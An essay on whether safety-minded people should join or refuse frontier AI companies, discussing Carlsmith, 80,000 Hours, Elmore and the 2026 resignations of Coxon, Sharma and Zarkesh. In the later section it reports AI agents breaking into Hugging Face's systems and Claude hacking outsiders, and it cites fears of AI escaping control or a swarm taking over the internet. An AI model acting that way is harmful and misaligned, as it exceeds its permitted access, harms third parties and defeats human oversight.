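Officials like those Thomson described had doubts about the policy. Hall worries more about leaders who have learned that responsible politicians must sometimes do terrible things, and who therefore persuade themselves that they have no doubts. Borrowing a question from Williams, he asks who the theory of dirty hands is for and how those people would use it.

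It might be for politicians. Suppose the security services ask a minister to authorise the torture of a man who, they say, knows where a bomb is. They will tell her that this time it really is necessary, as Hall remarks they always do. A responsible minister would know how often officials have said so falsely. She would also know that the philosopher's version assumes the police have the right man and torture will quickly get the truth out of him, and that she can rely on neither assumption. She would distrust her own judgement too, because making a tragic decision for the public could win her glory. Hall quotes the writer Ariel Dorfman, who observed that torturers generally think of themselves as dedicated patriots who get their hands dirty, and perhaps lose some sleep, to keep an ignorant majority safe.

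The theory might instead be meant to help citizens judge their leaders. Hall thinks it would make citizens less watchful. Politicians have an obvious interest in a less demanding public, and citizens rarely have the information to tell a justified wrong from an ordinary one, even afterwards.

Hall admits that a leader who refuses all violence for the sake of her own purity may be self-indulgent. He also grants that one can imagine cases in which the terrible act is justified. His worries concern grave violence, and he leaves open whether they extend to acts that are merely sordid, so they may not apply to the deal with the ward boss over school contracts.

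Walzer could accept much of this. He wrote that politicians break moral rules without being certain that they have found the best way to get the results they want, and that we don't want them to break the rules too quickly or too often. His politician is supposed to be reluctant for this reason. Hall's case against the theory therefore depends on whether talk of noble suffering makes real politicians less reluctant, and he has little direct evidence that it does. He notes that Boris Johnson, Theresa May and other British politicians brought up the ticking bomb when discussing torture before a parliamentary committee. They knew the example, but they might have said much the same without it.

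### Tillyris on politicians who do not suffer

If politicians are tempted to admire their own suffering, one response is to stop asking them to suffer. In *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, Tillyris (2019) argues against what he calls the "no pain, no gain" hypothesis, that a good politician must anguish over the wrongs he commits. He thinks politics and a life of moral innocence are different ways of life with different virtues, and that someone who chooses politics should know in advance that it will involve wrongdoing. Following the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, he calls this guilty knowledge and distinguishes it from guilty feelings. He thinks a politician needs the knowledge to see the harm his choices do, but doesn't need the feelings.

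Tillyris takes Hoederer as his model. Walzer suspects Hoederer of being a suffering servant, but Tillyris sees a calm man who does what he wants to do and has reason to do. Tillyris seems right that Hoederer isn't tormented. But Hoederer may still be rather pleased with himself, since he tells Hugo that his own hands are dirty up to the elbows, and a man can admire his own toughness as easily as his own pain.

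Tillyris also asks why anyone assumes that inner conflict must hurt. He suggests that people think of it as a malfunction, like an illness, and traces this idea to Plato's picture of the healthy soul as harmonious. Borrowing a point from the political theorist Derek Edyvane, he says the reasoning is circular, because people infer that conflict is a malfunction from the fact that it hurts, and then conclude that it ought to hurt because it is a malfunction. He thinks some people find conflict invigorating.

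This is a good argument against the claim that every decent politician must suffer. But Williams had a practical reason for wanting reluctant politicians. He thought that only people who are disinclined to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of not doing them when they aren't. Tillyris has to show that guilty knowledge can restrain a politician as well as reluctance does. His main historical example is Winston Churchill, who called for a "devastating, exterminating attack" on Germany by heavy bombers. Tillyris says Churchill understood the moral costs of his choices and faced them calmly. But one of Tillyris's notes quotes the scholar Alex Bellamy, who found nothing to indicate that Churchill had moral concerns about terror-bombing when the campaign began. If Bellamy is right, Churchill may have been calm about the bombing because he had no moral concerns about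 it. It matters a great deal whether the politician choosing the targets has guilty knowledge or no scruples, but the two can look exactly alike from outside.

### The insider's reply

An insider can answer that some people in his position prevented harm they could not have prevented from outside. Bonhoeffer's colleagues, for example, needed their posts in military intelligence to get fourteen Jews to Switzerland on forged papers. It would be absurd to accuse those rescuers of being infatuated with their own guilt.

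The insider can also say that his guilt makes him more careful. Walzer discusses a utilitarian version of this claim, in which a good man feels guilty when he breaks a moral rule and is therefore reluctant to break one. He objects that a man who thinks his guilt is merely useful, and that he has done nothing wrong, will probably stop feeling it. So the restraint works best in someone who believes he has actually wronged somebody. Even then it may wear off. Tillyris cites the philosopher János Kis's warning that politicians risk gradually losing the ability to notice anything wrong in what they do, so an insider who feels guilty at first can't assume that he will still notice his wrongs years later.

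To tell a careful insider from one who relishes his burden, it would help to know what he did that a loyal official in the same job would not have done. Forging papers is strong evidence, while an objection that his superiors invited, heard politely and ignored is much weaker. It would also help to know whether he decided beforehand what would make him resign or speak out, told someone who would hold him to it, and followed through. Without such a commitment, he could always find a later issue to wait for, as Thomson's doubters could.

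Another kind of evidence is whether George wants to know what his work does to people. Walzer describes the custom of giving some members of a firing squad blanks, so that none of them knows whether he is really an executioner. He sees nothing wrong with this if the men believe the execution is just. But a man might think the prisoner is innocent and take part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort him, Walzer says, he doesn't take the prisoner's innocence seriously. If George really stayed at the laboratory to slow the research, he will want to see the test results, however much they upset him. If he learns that his rival has lost interest in weapons and that he is no longer needed there, he will be relieved, whereas disappointment would probably mean that he had grown fond of his sacrifice.

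Some of this evidence may not exist until long afterwards. Bonhoeffer would have looked like a loyal agent to an outsider in 1942, because his life depended on looking like one. So it is unfair to demand proof from an insider working in secret against a murderous government. Thomson's colleagues risked only their influence and perhaps their careers, and the people they needed to convince were in the same meetings.

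## The arguments for joining and for refusing a frontier AI developer

An insider is easier to judge if he says before he starts why he is taking the job and what would make him leave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies the risks of advanced AI, did this in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He explained that he was moving to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

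Carlsmith's post makes many of the criticisms that an opponent of Anthropic would make. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's whole future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes the disaster or plays an important part in it. He says that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The best plan he knows of is either to get lucky or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world would not yet allow any company to try.

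Carlsmith thinks the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for building it is that someone else will build it anyway. The older chemist said much the same to George. But that argument concerns what the company may do, and Carlsmith needs a different one for taking the job, since he isn't taking it to keep out someone more zealous. He thinks the work suits him unusually well, and he expects to learn how a company makes the decisions he has been writing about from a distance. He isn't sure he is right to go, largely because he might do more good elsewhere.

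One objection to this particular job is that better instructions won't help much if the main danger comes from AIs that ignore their instructions. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he thinks an AI could also cause a catastrophe by following bad instructions, much as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he asked for. The instructions may also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

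### How Carlsmith answers the general objections

Some people think that Anthropic does more harm than good because it adds to the race between companies, and that nobody should work for such an organisation. Carlsmith thinks it probably does more good than harm. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models and share what it learns, set an example of careful testing, and argue credibly for regulation, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He admits he is less sure of this than he would like. In a footnote he adds that he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do good when that would cripple its business, which is a large concession because his list of good actions includes advocating for pauses.

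Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends on the answer, though. By default, he says, an employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so a job at a harmful institution is usually harmful. But a particular job can reduce the harm. A safety inspector at a reckless mining company may save lives even if the company ought to close. Carlsmith knows people who do safety work at companies he trusts much less than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to be there.

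Joining might also make Carlsmith less candid. He and Anthropic agreed that it must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but that he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expects some informal pressure, and says that being unable to write as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. Many employees have less freedom than this, but outsiders may most want to hear about his work on Claude, which he needs approval to write about.

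He also worries about his judgement. He published his main views before he joined, and he plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views. But he won't promise never to move towards his colleagues' opinions, because they may sometimes be right. That is reasonable, though it leaves him with no easy way to tell whether he has changed his mind because of good arguments or because of the people around him.

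In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he would accept shares in Anthropic when he might one day have to say that a model was too dangerous to train or release. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He said he would take the shares for now, partly because he could give the money away and partly for his own security and his family. He added that he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee who also owns shares replied that the money has a tiny effect compared with other pressures, such as friends, a stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. Another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both may be right, in which case giving up the shares would remove only part of the bias.

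He says less about the concentration of talent. He accepts that when so many safety-minded people work at one company, they may start to think alike and become reluctant to criticise it. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on making this worse.

Finally, Carlsmith's arrival could make people trust Anthropic more than they should. He says that joining does signal something about the company, because he would feel less comfortable at some of its competitors. He wrote the post partly to limit that signal. In it he says that he worries more about AIs escaping human control than he thinks most of his new colleagues do, that he might have pushed harder for regulation, and that Anthropic was wrong to have had secret agreements stopping former staff from criticising it. But many people will hear only that someone known for worrying about AI risk has joined the company.

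### The advice from 80,000 Hours

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls the question complicated and divides jobs by what they mainly do. It recommends considering AI safety research, some governance work, the design of policies for releasing models, and security work to prevent model theft. It says these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that increases it overall.

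It says most other jobs at these companies mainly make the companies more successful and bring very powerful AI closer. They include sales, fundraising, personnel and building larger models. It advises people to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them.

According to 80,000 Hours, "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak defence of taking a harmful job. A company that offers you a job probably expects you to do it better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of good people, so an extra candidate may add to the work they get done. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would happen anyway, which is nearly what Glover called the Solzhenitsyn principle.

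80,000 Hours quotes an adviser who reasoned that about 6,000 authors attended a leading AI conference in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the field by only 1/6,000. The experience, however, might make that person far more useful to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people could use it to justify unethical acts. Glover's principle of divisibility gives another reason for caution, since a six-thousandth of a very large harm can still be large.

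Its other warnings resemble those of people who oppose joining. It says wanting to influence a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join, that colleagues may make you take the risks less seriously, and that high pay can keep people in jobs they think they should leave. It advises people who do join to keep friends and savings outside the company and be ready to quit.

80,000 Hours discloses that a cofounder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. This connection is a reason to check 80,000 Hours' arguments carefully, though a company would be unlikely to fund advice against taking most of its jobs.

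### The case for refusing

Some people advise engineers never to work at a frontier AI company, even on safety. They argue that such a company mainly produces research that makes AI more capable, and that its safety work mostly helps it to continue. For example, researchers developed a way to train models on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make models easier to control, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Companies can even use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving their products. 80,000 Hours accepts that safety research can speed up AI development, but guesses that much of it still reduces risk overall.

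These opponents doubt that a newcomer can steer a company. He would have to gain influence without adopting the company's outlook, push against its commercial interests, and keep his position long enough to make a difference. He could plan to warn the public when things become dangerous, but the company may show its most sensitive work only to senior staff. He can probably give such a warning only once, and he may wait too long for evidence that outsiders would find convincing. Thomson's doubters had the same difficulty in choosing when to use their influence. The opponents add that anyone good enough to get the job could do good research elsewhere or help governments prepare to regulate AI.

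Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025), she tells people who work for AI companies to quit. She writes mainly for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She thinks it made some sense for them to join when the companies were small and their standards unsettled. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the companies had a valuable product and were racing each other. She argues that one more idealist in a firm of a thousand people could not then change its direction, and that the influence "goes entirely the other way".

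Elmore thinks the greatest harm is that people stop speaking out about the danger. Some have signed agreements that restrict what they can say. Others want a job at one of the companies, or don't want to upset friends who work there. She would accept losing whatever insiders achieve if it meant these people would campaign openly for regulation.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Elmore, said that her claim that corruption is inevitable didn't match his impression of people who had joined. He thought the pressure to keep quiet was greater for people who want jobs in AI policy, and that working at a frontier company can give someone more knowledge and a more respectful audience. At most, he said, her argument shows that *some* people should keep their distance from the companies. There is evidence for his view, since several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public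 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. Carlsmith hadn't signed when a reader asked him about it. He said he was unsure what kind of public support to require and might still sign. Elmore could point out that the signers are a small part of the workforce, and that nobody can count those who kept quiet.

Another commenter asked Elmore whether the companies would get worse if all the effective altruists left and less careful people replaced them. She answered that almost nothing would change, because the companies follow their own plans whoever fills those posts. So she doesn't expect resignations to slow the companies down directly, but she does expect the people who leave to strengthen the movement outside. Her prediction also limits her accusation that a safety researcher is a villain's henchman. If the company would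 do the same without him, the accusation can be true of what he takes part in, but not of his effect on the company.

### How much acceleration a joiner can afford

Two people arguing online about whether to join put numbers on the disagreement. In their example, the companies have a 20 per cent chance of working out how to make superintelligence safe, and researchers outside them have an 80 per cent chance if they get enough time. The two chances are independent, and either success would be enough. Someone who joins a company raises its chance by 0.01 of a percentage point but also helps it move faster, which leaves the outsiders less time.

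The 0.01 he adds to the companies' chance of success matters only if the outsiders fail, which has a probability of 0.2. Any reduction in the outsiders' chance matters only if the companies fail, which has a probability of 0.8. Joining therefore does harm overall if it lowers the outsiders' chance by more than 0.0025 (0.01 × 0.2/0.8). If the two chances were swapped, he could lower the outsiders' chance by up to 0.04 (0.01 × 0.8/0.2), sixteen times as much, before joining did harm overall.

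So two people can agree about what a job involves and still disagree about whether to take it, because one expects the solution to come from inside the companies and the other doesn't. The calculation also omits the fact that a solution found by outsiders is useful only if the companies adopt it, and to do that they may need safety researchers on staff who understand it.

### Selfish refusers and indispensable insiders

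After several safety researchers left OpenAI, someone arguing for joining wrote online that symbolic protests have some value, but that protecting one's ideals and one's reputation within a group is also partly selfish. The writer thought that most arguments against joining were influenced by a wish to impress other people who worry about AI. This claim about motive would be hard to establish for refusers in general. It is also unclear which group they would be trying to impress. Refusing might win admiration among people who want a pause, but Elmore complains that many of her former allies now admire Anthropic.

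What the refuser gave up matters under Williams's test. A commenter on Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Someone who turns that down for a modest salary at a charity is probably not just protecting his reputation. The test does not apply to the many people who denounce such jobs without having been offered one.

Carlsmith makes a milder complaint in a footnote, where he says that parts of the AI safety community have been too "purist" and "fastidious" about the possibility that safety work speeds up AI. He is claiming that these people gave this risk too much weight, though his words suggest squeamishness. They could answer him with evidence about how much safety work has sped up AI, without having to defend their character.

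Critics of insiders are often blunter. *The moral critic of the AI industry*, the introduction to an interview with Elmore, reports that she called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his post "grade A cope". The interviewer had found Carlsmith's reasoning anguished and thought he deserved some understanding, though perhaps not sympathy, since the move would presumably make him a lot of money. After reading Elmore's reaction, the interviewer wondered whether even this was too forgiving.

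Calling someone a sellout means accusing him of taking a job for the money. Carlsmith has admitted that he cares about the money, both for himself and for what he could give away, but someone can want a high salary and still take a job for other reasons. A critic would need some evidence that Carlsmith would have refused the same work at his old pay.

Calling the post "cope" is a claim that Carlsmith wrote it to make himself feel better. His long list of reasons against joining doesn't rule this out. Near the end he writes that part of him feels heavy about the work, and Walzer's suffering servant also speaks of his heavy heart. Nobody can tell from the post whether Carlsmith's misgivings will make him do anything a colleague without them would not do.

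Other critics say insiders cast themselves as indispensable. Alberto, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes people who go to work because they believe AI will kill everyone if they don't. He praises Jacob Coxon for leaving Anthropic, and thinks many who leave have stopped trusting the reasoning that "anointed them as saviors". In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore told Shapira that Amanda Askell, the philosopher in charge of shaping Claude's character, was egocentric and hubristic for thinking it acceptable for one company to write the values of a machine that might look after humanity. Shapira replied that Askell leads a team and can consider other people's views.

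Elmore's objection to one company choosing those values is serious whether or not Askell is vain. But holding the job isn't evidence of vanity, and neither is simply believing that one's presence makes a difference, which is a claim about effects. Elmore makes a similar claim about the people she urges to quit when she tells them they can have a positive effect right now by leaving.

Jason, a commenter on Elmore's post, offered a better reason for insiders to doubt themselves. He suspects that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, although the two must balance across a whole group. A few people at a company may well influence others more than they are influenced, but a newcomer has no special reason to expect to be one of them.

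Elmore has also given insiders a self-regarding reason to leave. She asks them to imagine that governments have stopped AI development in time and that the public now sees the people who built it as villains, some of whom may go to jail. Anyone who resigned for this reason would be protecting their own reputation or freedom. Elmore says that people who don't care enough about the consequences should think about jail, so she presumably knows that it isn't the best reason, but it could still persuade them to leave.

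### Whether taking part is wrong whatever its effects

In the same interview Elmore compares insiders' reasoning to the defence at the Nuremberg trials that the accused had only followed orders. She calls "I had to because of the counterfactual" the "Anthropic defense", and objects that the company can imagine whatever alternative would justify what it wants to do. Arendt's officials had also said that worse people would have taken their places. The comparison is unfair to most insiders in one important way, since they hope to prevent deaths, whereas the Nuremberg defendants had helped cause them. But Elmore is right that nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had never existed, though the same is true of what would have happened if its safety staff had all left to campaign.

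Carlsmith accepts that a job could do good overall and still be wrong. He says in his footnote on ethics that the job would also have to be deontologically permissible, and he doesn't try to settle whether it is. He relies on a reasonably strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to work there.

One could build an argument against Carlsmith from his own post. He says that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on every living person, and almost none of those people have agreed to it. Perhaps each of them could complain about anyone who helps. He could reply by comparing himself to the mine inspector. The miners have a complaint against the owner, but not against the inspector, whose whole job is to make them safer. Carlsmith's position is less clear, because a well-behaved Claude is both safer and easier to sell. If the sales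 pay for a more dangerous model, he has helped to impose the risk as well as to reduce it.

The same footnote mentions a different worry, from decision theory. On some theories, a person should choose as if he were choosing for everyone who reasons as he does. The race to build AI resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. On these theories, perhaps Anthropic should stop, because it would want every company to follow that policy. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic isn't choosing for them.

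That reply works well for rival companies but less well for researchers weighing job offers, because the other safety researchers deciding whether to join Anthropic probably do reason much as Carlsmith does. If he is in effect choosing for all of them, he is choosing to put most of them in one company, and he had less to say about that objection than about any other.

### Where the two sides disagree

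Both sides think the danger is grave, and Carlsmith and Elmore both want the world to hold back. Cotton-Barratt, who defends joining, thinks that a worldwide pause would be harder to achieve than any past arms treaty, because AI is so valuable economically. Elmore thinks it is easier than making superintelligence safe. This affects what each of them expects people to achieve outside the companies. Apart from that, they disagree about four things:

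- The marginal effect of one person. When a commenter asked why the companies pay safety-minded staff so much if they aren't really helping, another replied that they might be helping to build profitable AI without making it any safer. High pay therefore shows that a company values someone's work, but not that the public should.
- How far the job changes the person. Jason suggested that people who join could live well below their salaries, keep friends elsewhere and publicly name in advance the events that would make them leave. Carlsmith has done some of this. But his stated conditions for leaving, that he can't write as he wants or that he comes to think the job a mistake, depend on his later judgement, which is the very thing that might change. A condition that outsiders could check would be more reassuring.
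- What joining tells other people. A reader of Elmore's *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* took her to be criticising people who believe the companies may well kill everyone and stay friendly with them anyway, as well as those who take their salaries. The reader disagreed, though without much confidence. If Elmore is right, a careful explanation like Carlsmith's doesn't undo the harm, because his friends will find it more awkward to condemn a company he works for.
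- Whether taking part is wrong regardless of its effects. Someone who thinks that it is can accept all of Carlsmith's estimates and still refuse. He would have to say which jobs count as taking part, and whether they include testing the models for a government or a charity. Elmore objects that outside researchers depend on the companies to let them examine the models at all.

Better evidence could settle much of the first two disagreements and some of the third, but not the last. Someone who refuses to join on that last ground needn't claim that his refusal will slow anyone down.

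## Whether leaving or staying changes what AI developers do

People who accuse a refuser of keeping his hands clean assume that he could have done some good by staying, while Elmore assumes that safety researchers achieve very little where they are. Both assumptions are about what happens at a company when one employee stays or leaves, and three people who left Anthropic in 2026 provide some evidence about them.

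### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, with only the last four months or so at Anthropic. In posts on X, he announced that he had resigned that day and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that he thought OpenAI's staff, unlike Anthropic's, had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his remark that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". He was especially worried about AI that develops its own successors. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that he found it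 strange to program so little now that AI systems did much of his work.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call the safety work at either company fake. Coxon thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. Carlsmith had written something very similar before he joined, but Coxon drew the opposite conclusion and left the industry.

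Coxon resigned on Tuesday 8 September, though reports disagree about the day. Nolan says Monday, while The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) give Tuesday. The copy of his post on Harici, a Turkish news site, is dated Wednesday 9 September. The number X assigns to each post encodes the time, and Coxon's corresponds to 00:04 UTC on Wednesday, which was just after 5 p.m. on Tuesday in California.

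According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety. The company was preparing to list at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, so he probably gave up a good deal of money. By Williams's test of sacrifice, that counts against the suspicion that he mainly wanted to think well of himself. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but they gave him no reason to accuse the company, since he would lose money if his warning hurt it.

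Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI to do what people intend) at Anthropic, replied about 80 minutes later that Coxon was correct. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. About five hours later, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and, like Hubinger, kept his job, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

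Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan thinks this resignation differed because current staff publicly confirmed what the departing employee said. If she is right, two employees who stayed contributed to the effect of the industry's best-known resignation.

### Before and after 8 September

The resignation came in the middle of a great deal else:

- In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe incidents involving its own models. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies said at the time that they were pausing some evaluations.
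- Both had also paused some training before Coxon resigned. Nolan describes this as partly a response to growing concern, including among the employees who had signed the July letter.
- On 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.
- In the days after Coxon's posts, some employees urged their executives to pause. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, quote a message from an Anthropic group chat: "Jacob took the group chat public". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a staff meeting that he was willing to slow down alongside rival companies.
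- On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is the closest the company's leadership has come to answering Coxon publicly. He wrote that two things had convinced him, and Coxon's resignation was not one of them. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatically devoted collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

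Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access to check its safety practices and report incidents. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement including authoritarian states. He said that pacing did not mean halting training. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, and within 72 hours the American president had called fear of AI a hoax.

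The timing is weak evidence that the researcher who quit on Tuesday changed his employer's policy by Saturday. The pauses came before he quit. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman saying that pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks. Amodei may well have started his 3,800-word essay, which included a three-part plan, before Tuesday. The July break-ins could also have moved the researcher and Amodei separately, in which case the resignation and the essay would have come close together even if neither affected the other.

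The resignation came during a week of other AI news. The day before, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had given a warning, and OpenAI had just announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. On the day of the resignation, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular podcast. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, says people had been warning about AI risk for years, but this warning came when the public was ready to react. He notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* beforehand, though he thinks nobody expected the posts to spread as they did. They had more than 115 million views by the next day.

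The resignation may still have had an effect, most plausibly on the people who stayed. Several of them told Isaac and Conger that they saw it as a moment to call for more caution. It is much harder to establish how executives responded to those calls. A dated draft of Amodei's essay would help, as would an account from someone who was present when Anthropic decided to admit the evaluators. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto suggests that Coxon played a smaller role, helping to make safety a mainstream concern and so making people more likely to welcome Amodei's proposal. That could be true even if Amodei would have written the same proposal anyway.

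Much of what Coxon objected to also continued. Both companies still planned to sell shares to the public, and they feared that agreeing with each other to slow down would break competition law. At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Sharma and Zarkesh

Mrinank Sharma resigned in February 2026 as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing misuse of the company's models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes his letter, in which he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that he and his colleagues constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. He hoped to study poetry and become invisible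 for a while.

Some readers thought Sharma's letter resigning from Anthropic was about himself. PC Gamer called it one of the wackiest letters one could read, noting its four footnotes and closing poem. The blogger armageddonprose called it self-serving in *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* and complained that people who write such letters never explain the dangers in detail or say what they will do about them. The letter does talk a lot about Sharma's integrity and what he feels called to do. But in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma says he only wanted to say goodbye honestly and didn't expect so many people to share the letter. A farewell to colleagues is naturally about the person leaving, and he never claimed that his departure would change the company.

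There is no sign that Sharma's departure changed what Anthropic did. Later that month Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but nothing connects this with his departure. His leaving may also have done harm. Ethan Perez, a safety leader at Anthropic, said Sharma's work had been critical to making Anthropic and other AI companies much safer than they would otherwise have been, according to Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry*. People often praise departing colleagues this way, but if Perez was right, the effect of Sharma's departure depends largely on who took over his work.

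Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, both warning of terrible danger. Coxon made a specific accusation against two companies, two colleagues publicly backed him, and the July break-ins had made people more willing to believe him. Two cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

Shaya Zarkesh, another Anthropic researcher, left at about the same time as Coxon but did not publish his open letter to former colleagues until 1 December. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article, summarises the letter. Zarkesh had left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic made the world better. He praised its research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it had made for safety, but he thought it pushed AI forward largely because it trusted nobody else to lead. This gave people at the company a constant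 reason to think badly of their rivals' intentions.

He included himself. While he worked there he had described the culture as a hive mind, but he did not realise that its distrust of other companies might be turning important partners into enemies. He had been afraid of OpenAI, and he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. Zarkesh's testimony is useful because Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours both worry that a job changes what people believe, and he recognised his own bias only after he left. Such a bias also weakens the argument for staying, since an insider who overestimates how reckless the rivals are will overestimate how much good he does by helping his own company stay ahead of them.

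Leaving can bias people as well. Zarkesh says that talking with hundreds of people in AI and the media after he left made him more certain that he was right to go. Those conversations may have given him good reasons, but both people who leave such a job and people who stay in one have a motive to conclude that they were right.

It is too early to look for effects of his letter. Anthropic announced its latest safety measures the day before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused them.

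### What Anthropic did with worried people inside it

Those measures are the best recent evidence for the insiders' side. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The outside evaluators he promised in September had also started work.

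When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin asked what sort of company Anthropic really was, Amodei pointed to its delay in releasing a model called Mythos, its strict filtering of dangerous biological material, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, among other things. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

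Calvin also listed things Anthropic had done. It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power and was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that claim. It had also circulated a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

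The promise to pause matters most for an insider. Anthropic had said it would stop developing more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (Axios, quoted by armageddonprose). If the leading companies are usually only a few months apart, the new promise may seldom require Anthropic to delay.

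So Anthropic can still choose to delay, as it did in November, but staff trying to influence it from inside can no longer hold it to a rule. A researcher who thought a model was unsafe could once point to the company's promise, and her managers had to explain why it did not apply. Now she has to persuade them that waiting is worth it while they fear a competitor.

Marks's remark about seniority further weakens the insider's case. If the most senior people are the most worried, the company dropped its promise under leaders who already took the danger seriously. An insider who hopes to help by making her bosses worry more may find that they are already worried. She would do better to bring them a safeguard that is practical for them to adopt, or evidence that a rival would adopt it too.

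Neither list shows how much influence employees had. Amodei has worried about AI risk since before he founded the company, and he might have ordered the November delay even if no employee had spoken up. The case for employee influence is stronger for the summer pauses, which Nolan links partly to staff concern, but the companies had also just discovered that their models were breaking into other people's computers.

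### When a threat to leave works

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that members of a declining organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He thought managers pay more attention to complaints from people who might leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most, and would have complained loudest, go first. He had seen this with the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries. The railways had public money to fall back on and did not improve.
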